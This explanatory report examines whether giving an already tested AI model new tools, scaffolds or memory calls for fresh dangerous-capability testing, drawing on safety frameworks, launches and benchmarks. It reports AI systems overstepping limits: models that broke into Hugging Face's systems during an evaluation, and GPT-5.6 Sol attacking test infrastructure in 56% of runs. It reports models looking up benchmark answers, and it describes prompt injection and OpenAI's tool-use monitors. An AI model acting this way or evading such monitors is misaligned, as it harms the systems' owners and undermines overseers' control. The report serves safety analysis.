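# Whether Adding Tools to an Existing AI Model Calls for New Dangerous-Capability Testing

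## Models, scaffolds and the case for testing again

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Leading AI companies run these tests on their new models, and several have published a policy, or safety framework, that sets out what they will do if a model shows dangerous capabilities. Between new models, these companies also release products that give an already tested model new tools, such as a web browser, a code terminal or control of a computer's mouse and keyboard. The model in the product may be identical to the one they tested, and people disagree about whether it needs testing again.

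### One task, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces text. It answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls and no way to run itself again. The scaffold is ordinary software around the model that lets it work through a task by sending it prompts, running its tool calls and returning the results. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as a browser or a terminal.

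The terms "scaffold" and "harness" have no settled definitions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models and software, defines "scaffold" as the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that the model works from, and "harness" as the program that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. Many engineers use "harness" for everything that isn't the model. Here, "scaffold" covers what the glossary calls the scaffold and the harness.

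*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by the OpenAI engineer Bolin, explains how Codex, the company's programming agent, works internally. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the software.

The scaffold builds a prompt around the user's request before the model receives it. The prompt opens with general instructions and a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. In Bolin's example, the tools are a shell for running commands on the user's machine, a planning tool, a web search and a weather-forecast service that the user has connected. The scaffold then specifies which folders the model may write to, what network access it has and when it must ask the user before running a command. Finally, it adds the current working directory, followed by the user's request.

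The model first replies with a structured request to run the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of the file. The scaffold runs the command, appends the request and the printed text to the prompt, and queries the model again. The model now has the file's contents in its input and can request another command, such as one to read the source code or write the diagram. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, just a message telling the user that it has written the diagram. If the user answers that something is missing, the scaffold sends the whole history back to the model with the complaint at the end, and the loop starts over.

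At every step, the model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a description of each tool and the results the tool returns, but not the code behind it. A developer can therefore add a new tool without changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training.

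Bolin points out that a programming agent's main output is often the code it has written or changed on someone's machine, rather than its closing message. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls in the loop. Each result returns to the model, so when a command fails, the error message becomes part of the next prompt and the model can try something else.

An agent product is a model, a scaffold and tools that a company releases together so that the model can carry out tasks with many steps. One example is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combined a browser that the model operated visually, a terminal for running code, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive.

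An affordance is an action that a product's tools and permissions make available to the model. Permissions matter as much as tools in determining what the model can do. At launch, OpenAI restricted the ChatGPT agent terminal's internet access mostly to fetching images and certain datasets. With an open connection, the same terminal would have given the model many more affordances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends that developers limit how a system can use even the affordances it needs for its task. Such limits do not always cover every tool. In Codex, the restrictions that the scaffold describes to the model apply to the built-in shell, but services that the user connects have to enforce their own.

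### Tests, thresholds and frameworks

The case for testing models in this way predates today's agent products. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers need to know whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattack or manipulation, and whether it is inclined to use them for harm. Dangerous-capability evaluations address the first question, and they are the tests at issue when a developer adds tools.

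Evaluators compare test scores with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. At "High", a system could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. At "Critical", a system could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. In biology, "High" means the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

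*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) lists what a usable threshold requires. There should be reason to think that a model at that level makes the threat more likely. Experts should be able to agree from the results whether the model has passed the threshold. The test's designers should set the threshold before they see the scores. The first requirement has some bearing on added tools, because the likelihood of the threat depends on the product people actually have, including its tools.

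The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, describes safety frameworks as protocols that typically take an if-then form, in which a developer takes specified safety or security measures if its systems reach a predefined threshold. The developer reports its tests of a model or product in a system card. A fresh assessment here means running the dangerous-capability evaluations again for a new product and documenting the result. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT agent. It treated the launch as High capability in biology as a precaution, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

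### Three changes in one launch

Tools are one of several ways to improve a model after its main training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls these methods "post-training enhancements" and sorts them into five types: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, techniques for choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning (a further, much smaller round of training). An agent product can use all five at once. Decisions about retesting need to distinguish between three changes.

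The simplest case is adding tools to a model whose weights are unchanged. For example, the scaffold now lists a browser among the available tools and runs it when the model produces a call. Most tool use on Anthropic's platform works this way: an outside programmer writes a description of a function, and the model calls the function relying only on that description. The weights stay the same, but the prompt changes because it now contains the description. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues treat such text as part of the system to be examined. They give the example of a model with no skill at cyberattack, which may gain that skill by reading a manual for attack software included in its prompt.

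A developer can also train the model further to use particular tools. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with a few common tools, including the shell, the text editor and desktop control, using the exact tool descriptions it publishes. The company says that Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it would with custom tools that do the same job. It gives no figures for this claim about its own product, but the mechanism is plausible. Such training means that the weights in the product may differ from the weights in the earlier test. It can also take very little computation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning WebGPT, an early model that learned to answer questions with a browser, took about 0.01% of the computation used in the original training. They still classify WebGPT under tools, so the older literature needs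 careful reading, because evidence about "tools" often reflects the combined effect of tools and training.

An agent that takes a hundred steps also uses far more computation than a chatbot that answers once, and models often do better with more computation. Davidson and colleagues estimated that one 2023 scaffold, which had a model explore and revise its solutions to programming problems, cost about 80 times as much to run as a plain answer, with no additional training. In principle, a tester could separate the effect of extra computation from that of tools by giving the old model the same number of attempts and the same time without connecting it to anything new.

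The question of whether tools alone justify new testing arises only when a developer adds them to a model whose weights have not changed. If the weights have changed, the developer has a different model and a reason to test it, whatever tools it has. If the model is only allowed to run longer, the need for new tests depends on how long the earlier tests let it run. ChatGPT agent involved more than added tools. OpenAI described it as a new model in the same family as o3, an earlier release, and had trained it to ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases and to resist malicious instructions planted in web pages. People outside the company therefore cannot tell how much of any difference between its scores and o3's came from the browser.

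### The argument for a fresh assessment

Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit for any proposed change to a system's affordances, including plugins and scaffolding. They base this on a distinction between three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do with any imaginable set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do by using its current affordances to gain others. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers could use a browser to find an online calculator. Adding them is then a reachable capability, although the model is no better at arithmetic. On this account, new tools expand a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but leave its absolute capabilities unchanged.

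Applied to an agent product, the argument has four steps:

1. Capability thresholds concern what a model can do in use.
2. Tools can raise what a model can do in use.
3. The developer's earlier tests did not measure that raised level.
4. So the developer must test the product again.

A developer could reply that thresholds describe the model's own absolute capabilities. On that reading, a new tool can never push a model over a threshold, because the model was either over it already or is not over it now. OpenAI's own summary of its framework allows both readings, since it requires safeguards for "systems" that reach High capability but describes reports that assess whether a "model" has crossed a threshold. But a developer that applies thresholds to absolute capabilities must already have measured them, which means having tested the model with tools good enough to bring them out. The disagreement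 is then about whether the earlier tests did this.

Both sides agree that tools can help with some tasks, but they disagree about how much tools help with dangerous ones. The answer seems to vary by field. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that examined ChatGPT agent before its release, found it roughly level with o3 on tasks that gain little from finding and analysing many sources, and better than o3 on tasks that gain a lot. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the agent performed about as well as o3. ChatGPT agent had new training as well as new tools, so neither result isolates the effect of the tools. The two sides also disagree about what counts as an increase in capability. Some tools let a user do faster or more cheaply what was already possible, and whether that should count towards a threshold depends on what the threshold was meant to measure.

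The claim that earlier tests missed the capability added by tools can be partly checked against the record, which differs between products. Developers often supply tools during testing. In its cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI gives the model a Linux machine with common attack software and a scaffold for running commands. It had also published a score for o3 with browsing, on a test of fixing faulty laboratory protocols, before ChatGPT agent existed. If the tools in the test were as good as those in the product, the claim fails for that product. But OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and says that different scaffolding, longer runs or further fine-tuning could bring out more capability. It therefore matters a great deal how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's capabilities (elicitation), and whether they left a safety margin between the score and the threshold to allow for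 later improvements.

Finally, the conclusion goes further than the premises justify. Someone could accept all of them and still hold that a developer may estimate the effect of a new tool, or check it with a few well-chosen tests, without repeating the whole set. Sharkey and colleagues do not insist on the whole set either. Their audits can include risk assessments and scenario planning along with evaluations, and the depth of an audit should be in proportion to the system's capabilities and affordances. Frequent changes also make repeated audits impractical. OpenAI said it built automated evaluations that it can repeat often because models were improving more quickly, sometimes without a major training run. Tools can change even faster. The weather service in Bolin's example is a new affordance by any definition, and he notes that plugged-in services of this type can change the list of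 tools they offer in the middle of a conversation. Auditing every such change is unworkable, so anyone who accepts the argument has to say which tools require an audit.

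## What tools change: capability, ease of use and exposure

The argument for a fresh assessment starts from the claim that capability thresholds concern what a model can do in use. This claim doesn't specify who is using the model or how much work they have done beforehand. A browser or a terminal can change what a model does in use by changing its capability, ease of use or exposure, and each change needs a different check.

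A tool may raise a model's ceiling, which is the best performance that anyone can get from it. A tool may also make the ceiling easier to reach without raising it, so that people who can't program get results that experts already got by building their own scaffolds. Tools also expose a model by letting it take new actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and by feeding it outside material, some of which an attacker may have written to mislead it. One tool can have all three effects.

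A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters for testing. Suppose that experts who build their own scaffold can get a model to complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, while novices typing into a chat window get it to complete 20%. The developer then launches an agent product. Novices now reach 55%, while experts, who still prefer their own software, stay at 60%. A dangerous-capability evaluation that measures the model's best performance would give 60% both before and after the launch, so it would miss the novices' improvement. An uplift study, which compares how well people do with and without a system, would detect it. Neither would reveal that a web page can trick the product into emailing a user's files to a stranger. To find that out, the developer has to test its safeguards by checking whether the model follows instructions planted in a page, what the permissions let it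 do, and whether anyone notices in time.

Tests that are too general can also miss a rise in a model's maximum capability. Davidson and colleagues distinguish enhancements that make a model better at most tasks, including harmful ones, from those that help in one narrow but potentially dangerous field. Their example of the second kind is connecting a model to robotic hardware that synthesises chemicals. They also observe that enhancements often work only once models are large enough, so a tool that did not help an earlier model may help a larger one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the survey for policymakers, cited a review of 16 enhancement methods as a reason for policy to anticipate such gains, though their size still has to be measured.

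### Whether ease of use counts

Making a task easier can matter for at least one important threshold, though a developer might argue that thresholds concern only what is possible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its High threshold in biology on help to novices, and it counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. OpenAI measures the help against what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021.

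OpenAI compares a novice using the product with a novice in 2021, so it doesn't matter that experts managed the same thing last year with a home-made scaffold. A product that changes nothing for experts can still help novices enough to meet the threshold. Since OpenAI counts the total help rather than the part a new tool adds, a browser that adds very little can bring a model to the threshold if it was just short of it, while one that adds a lot can leave a weak model well below it.

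Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI also treats scale and cost as part of the danger. It tracks a category of risk only if the harm is new, but a harm can count as new if existing tools could not have caused it at that scale, for that cost or in the hands of that kind of attacker. Its High threshold for cybersecurity concerns the removal of bottlenecks that limit how many operations attackers can run. A tool that let a criminal group run a hundred known attacks in the time it once needed for one could therefore matter under that threshold.

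A scaffold that makes a model more capable also makes that capability easier for others to reach once somebody shares it. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, but Davidson and colleagues point out that many more people can afford to enhance one. Because a scaffold is software, anyone who can install a published one gets much of what its author got. That is a good reason for a developer to study novices when it first opens a model to outside programmers, before it launches its own tool. The launch can still add many users, because many people who would never find, install and maintain someone else's scaffold will press a button in an app they already have.

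### Anthropic's case for computer use

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that could operate a computer. The model receives a screenshot, works out how many pixels to move the cursor, and replies with a click or typing for software on the user's side to carry out. Anthropic's research post *Developing a computer use model* argued that the feature mainly makes it easier for a model to use abilities it already has, without greatly improving them. On this view, a model that can plan a budget in a chat window is no better at planning when it can also click on the cells of a spreadsheet. Anthropic therefore worried mostly about present-day harms.

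Anthropic also assessed whether computer use raised the risk of the severe threats covered by its safety framework and concluded that the updated model remained at AI Safety Level 2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which had taken effect earlier that month, ties each level to a standard, a set of technical and operational measures for training and deploying models safely. At level 2, the model needed no stronger measures than Anthropic already had. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, its safety teams evaluated the computer-use capability itself and found no indicators of catastrophic risk. The company and outside testers also carried out red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

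The post is a poor argument for skipping tests, because Anthropic ran an assessment to check its theory about what the tool would do. The post gives no scores from that assessment, so it is hard for others to judge how close the result was.

The post itself shows a limit of the theory. Anthropic had trained the model to read a screen and to count pixels accurately, and explains that models struggle to give mouse commands without accurate pixel counting. The training used only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, yet the ability spread to other software faster than the researchers expected. The model also corrected itself and retried when it met an obstacle. This was a new skill, though a modest one, more like hand-eye coordination than knowledge of chemistry. The launch therefore combined a new tool with new training, and the level 2 finding covers both together.

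The finding also concerns an unreliable product. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer software on which people generally score 70–75%. It couldn't drag or zoom. During one recorded demonstration, it stopped coding to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. An attacker gains little from an assistant that fails about six tasks in seven, so a finding that it adds no risk doesn't automatically apply to a more reliable one.

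Anthropic wrote that computer use "might exacerbate" the risks of later models that need level 3 or level 4 safeguards, and gave this as a reason to release the feature early and learn from mistakes while the stakes were still lower. If computer use only lets a model apply skills it already has, it shouldn't affect whether the model crosses a threshold based on skills. It can still make a dangerous model more dangerous, because a skill has to be applied before it hurts anyone. A developer that accepts both points can't set a model's safety level from its skills alone.

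In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, Anthropic was saying that absolute capabilities had barely changed while contextual capabilities had grown. It therefore responded to the model's new exposure with practical measures. In the post, it warned of prompt injection, an attack in which malicious instructions in something the model reads override its original instructions. Anthropic gave programmers guidance on precautions and built classifiers, which are small automated detectors, to flag misuse. With the American elections approaching, it also steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. The post includes no study of how much further an unskilled user could get. That omission is easier to excuse than it would be for a consumer app, because the public beta was aimed at developers, many of whom could already build scaffolds.

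### Thresholds that mention tools

Two of OpenAI's thresholds refer to tools as well as a model's skills, which limits how many cases Anthropic's argument can settle. A "tool-augmented model" reaches Critical capability in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In biology, one way a model can reach Critical is if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" and then complete the whole cycle of making a biological threat without human help.

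The phrase "can be connected" in OpenAI's threshold refers to a possible connection, so a model may be over the threshold before any product connects it to anything. In that case, launching such a product later would not move the model over the threshold. Both sides of the dispute can use this wording. People who want new tests can point out that OpenAI counts what a model does with tools. A developer can reply that it used tools in the earlier tests for that reason, and that the new product adds nothing those tests left out.

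Under this wording, a model's status can also change while its weights stay the same. In 2025, a given model might be unable to finish the cycle with any existing laboratory equipment. If a manufacturer later sells equipment that is easier to control by software, the same model may meet the condition without its developer having done anything. Better attack software could have the same effect in cybersecurity. The result of such a test therefore depends partly on the tools that existed at the time.

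OpenAI's other thresholds don't mention tools, but some are hard to meet without them. One way to reach the High threshold in cybersecurity is to automate a cyberattack from start to finish, which a model can hardly do if it can't run commands. The High threshold in AI self-improvement is an impact comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and such an assistant could presumably run code.

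In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI declared Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that "with the right tools and access" the model can discover unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, without step-by-step human guidance. In one expert-led assessment, Astra built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying machine. The post's list of conditions for the threshold omits the words "tool-augmented", as does OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its August announcement that it could not rule out Critical capability. The omission looks like shorthand rather than a change of policy, since the September post describes the capability in terms of tools a few paragraphs before the list.

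OpenAI's handling of access to Astra is more informative than its choice of words. Its published benchmark results show what the model can do under Daybreak Blue, a scheme that gives defenders access to advanced cyber functions, not what it does in its default setting. OpenAI classified the model by something close to its maximum capability, then used safeguards to control how much of that capability each user could access. A developer that does this consistently can reasonably keep its capability finding when it later adds a tool, as long as the tool is no better than those used in the test. The developer would then check whether the safeguards still work.

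That check can take substantial work. OpenAI's framework lists the kinds of claim that could show that a model's risks are under control. One is that the model can't do harm because its restricted permissions leave it no way to act. This is a good safeguard for a chat window, but it fails as soon as the company adds a terminal with an open internet connection, even if the model is no more capable than before.

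OpenAI's own data suggest that a capability score is a poor guide to how a model behaves once it has such access. In a simulated cybersecurity evaluation, the company gave models a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier and less capable model, took that chance in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. A company that had measured only capability would have wrongly ranked Astra as the riskier model in this respect. However, the scenario is narrow, and OpenAI designed and ran the test itself.

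### A browser and a laboratory robot

Two imaginary launches illustrate the distinction. In the first, a company has offered a model to programmers since January through an interface that lets them attach any function they like, and some attach a browser. In June the company builds a browser into its consumer app without changing the model's weights. Real launches can come close to this. *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) notes that Anthropic didn't host a computer for the model when it introduced computer use. Programmers supplied their own and called the model as usual, sending it text and screenshots.

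The June launch does not raise the model's capability ceiling if outsiders could already build a browser connection as good as the company's. They may not have been able to, for example because the company allows longer runs than they can afford or has tuned its scaffold using records of the model's failures. The company could check by comparing its browser connection with the best public one on a few hard tasks, which would take much less work than a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations.

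The launch does change who can use a browser with the model. In January, only programmers could. A person with some training in biology and none in software, who counts as a novice under OpenAI's definition, can first use one in June. The company's earlier assessment already covers such novices if it assumed they would have a browser. If it studied them with only a chat window, the company still has to find out whether the browser gives them more uplift.

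Exposure also grows, because far more people are now sending the model to unvetted pages, often while logged in to their own accounts. But the company runs the browser itself, so it can block sites and cut off sessions, which it couldn't do on programmers' own machines. It still has to test whether those controls work.

Suppose a model in a text-only app can correctly describe every step of a dangerous laboratory procedure, in order, and question-and-answer tests have confirmed that it knows the procedure. The company then connects it to a laboratory robot. This doesn't change the result under a threshold that measures knowledge. But previously someone had to do the work by hand, and a novice might contaminate a sample, misread an instrument or give up. With the robot, the novice's lack of skill no longer matters. That change is decisive for a threshold based on completing the whole cycle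 without human intervention.

The earlier tests can't show how the model will do, because describing a procedure is different from carrying it out. Steps fail in ways that no description mentions, and the model has to notice the failure from an instrument reading and try something else. A question-and-answer test doesn't measure that ability. OpenAI's example of a biological evaluation tests both how useful the model's information is and how well the model works directly with relevant tools, such as by ordering materials online. A model that uses the robot needs a capability test with the equipment attached, or with a good simulation of it.

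The company could object that knowledge was always the dangerous part, but whether that is true depends on the attacker. A trained scientist with a laboratory may lack only the knowledge, in which case the robot mostly saves time. For a novice, the larger obstacle may be a lack of practical skill, which protected other people until the robot made that skill unnecessary.

The two launches differ in whether people outside the company could already have supplied the missing means. Counting affordances doesn't show this difference, because both launches give the model a new one. Programmers could already attach a browser to the first model, but nobody could connect the second to a robot except by copying its answers out by hand. The same test helps with other kinds of release. When a company publishes a model's weights, it gives up control of the ceiling, because anyone can then attach any tool.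 If a company offers a model only through its own app, each tool it adds may raise the ceiling.

### Monitoring and reviews tied to access

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Over the next four months, OpenAI tied much of its internal safety work to tools and access. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that its August measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had underlined the urgency. OpenAI also took the measures because it was concerned about Astra's cyber capability.

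On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and said it was restricting network and tool access for its more capable models. It had also begun monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained the reasoning. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. It considered these the riskiest because they could combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and networks. As a result, some work with tools went unmonitored. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI must now monitor all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it must monitor every run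 with tools, whatever its purpose.

The automated monitors check the model's tool calls and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to OpenAI, the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

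The rule depends on how capable the model is as well as on whether it has tools, so it doesn't cover a weak model with a terminal. This is a sensible way to rank tools, and it fits the finding by Davidson and colleagues that many enhancements do little until a model is large enough. Monitoring also works better than audits for connected services that change their tools mid-conversation, because a monitor that already runs whenever the model uses tools will cover new ones too. However, it can only catch behaviour that it classifies as suspicious.

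In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. By the end of October, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI*, the company was monitoring every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at or above Astra's level, along with all internal use of Codex.

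OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) makes the most direct link between access and assessment. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether its protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access", treating access as a separate item from capabilities.

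In the research stage, the model works in a sealed environment, and OpenAI trains its leading models without a live internet connection. Once employees start using the model for their own work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. Before allowing this internal use, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past Codex sessions to see how it tends to behave. It also tests how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour, and installs the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public. For external deployment, OpenAI adds further evaluations, a system card and, for the most capable models, testing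 by outsiders.

However, 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has strict controls on research partly because its researchers sometimes run larger set-ups than the public gets, such as a group of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A company's own staff may therefore have access to greater capabilities than any customer, long before there is a product to assess.

OpenAI's stage reviews support part of the case for testing again. OpenAI requires a new review when a model moves from research into internal use, even if its weights haven't changed, because the model can now reach more. But the tests it describes for that step mostly concern the model's behaviour and safeguards, which are what need testing when exposure grows. They don't commit OpenAI to measuring dangerous capabilities again whenever access widens. Adding a tool to a product that is already public doesn't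 move the model into a new stage, so whether OpenAI has to reassess it depends on its framework's separate rules on which deployments are covered.

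## How much tools and scaffolds raise measured capability

The argument for a fresh assessment depends on tools being able to make a model more capable in use. A clean test would run the same model on the same tasks with the same amount of computation, and change only the tools. Few published comparisons do this. Most keep the weights fixed but change the scaffold, the running time and the tools together. The measured gains range from none to 80 percentage points.

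### Restoring a model's memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. Players score higher if they need fewer actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the games, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the scaffold ARC Prize calls its Standard harness, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

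The two harnesses differed in memory, and neither gave Astra a browser or a terminal. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the hidden reasoning behind earlier moves and, when the conversation grows long, replaces the history with a summary (called compaction).

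ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting. The table gives both scores at each level, the gap between them in percentage points, and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
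| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the gap between the Standard and Provider Adapter scores ranges from about 36 points to about 80. The scores have no margins of error, and Astra's Standard score was, oddly, higher with no reasoning effort than with a little. But the Provider Adapter scores all lie within about three points of one another, so it is hard to attribute gaps ten times that size to chance.

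Extra computation doesn't explain the gain either. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and finished about 3.7 times faster. Better results from less computation are rare in this literature, so the Astra comparison is unusually persuasive evidence of a scaffold's effect.

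OpenAI had reported the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score, though the Astra results point the same way.

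OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and both ChatGPT and Codex let them do so. It is therefore as accurate to say that the generic harness reduced capability as that the other harness increased it. Either way, a developer that tested for dangerous capabilities in a scaffold with poor memory could badly misjudge what a product with good memory can do.

Comparisons between models are also misleading when the models are tested in different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports of the launch, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. It was still far ahead of Sol, but about two-fifths of the apparent gap came from the change of harness.

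### Mathematics and exam questions

Most agent products change more than memory. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace that Google DeepMind built around its ordinary Gemini models, without special training. A coordinating agent divides a problem into parallel lines of work. Other agents search the literature, write and run code, draft proofs and review one another's drafts.

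Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the co-mathematician on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems that mathematicians wrote as short research projects. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, so the system's developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), then the highest score on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had scored 19%.

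With only 48 problems, each score has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points either way, but a gap of about 14 problems is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less clear. Epoch normally runs models in its own scaffold, which can execute Python code and has a hard limit on tokens. The co-mathematician had no token limit and up to 48 hours for each problem. It could also use Gemini Deep Think, a separate Gemini system, to write proofs. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel work, the reviews and the tools, and acknowledge that their system probably cost more to run. Without a run of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same budget, nobody can say how much the tools contributed.

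Two problems from the team's own set of 100 show more clearly how tools can make a problem easier to solve. In one about geometric tilings, the co-mathematician turned the core of the question into a logic puzzle and gave it to an existing solver program. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think both tried to solve it with theory alone, which was far harder. In another, from representation theory, the co-mathematician looked up the exact wording of published theorems. The other models had no access to the literature and couldn't match the theorems they remembered to the conditions in the question.

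Search tools can also defeat the purpose of a test by letting the model look up the answers. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, and developers often publish scores with and without tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, gives the Claude Mythos Preview model's score as 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web, open pages and run code. Sampling error on 2,500 questions is about two points, so the eight-point gain is unlikely to be chance. But some web pages discuss the exam, so Anthropic blocked the ones it knew of, had another model review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up.

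The cheating that Anthropic caught seems to have had little effect on total scores. When Anthropic (2026) ran a better detector on results from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it found three more cases and lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro model gained more than twice as much as Mythos Preview, going from 42.7% to 60.0%, according to developer figures in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. Perhaps search helps less when a model can already answer more from memory. But DeepSeek doesn't describe the tools, so the two gains may not be comparable. Mythos Preview could also use up to three million tokens per question in the version with tools, so some of its gain may come from longer running time.

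### Offensive cybersecurity and biology

High scores in mathematics don't bring a model closer to a capability threshold in cybersecurity or biology. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) directly examined a dangerous skill, measuring how much an attacker on a small budget could improve an existing hacking agent. The study used a freely available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, in a published scaffold. On the main test, 36 puzzles from a security competition for high school students, the agent solved an average of 58% in a single attempt before any improvements.

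The researchers then compared five ways to improve the agent, each with a budget of eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. For less than $36, they raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, which implies a score above 81%. The most effective method had the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure and try again. None of the five gave the agent a new tool, and one changed the model's weights through further training.

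Much of the gain depends on retries, because the researchers count a puzzle as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds. An agent that solves a puzzle half the time will solve it 75% of the time in two independent attempts, without having become any better at it. This measure is fair when an attacker can retry without penalty, for example on a copy of a program on their own machine, but poor when the first failure locks the account. With only 36 puzzles, each one also changes the score by almost three percentage points.

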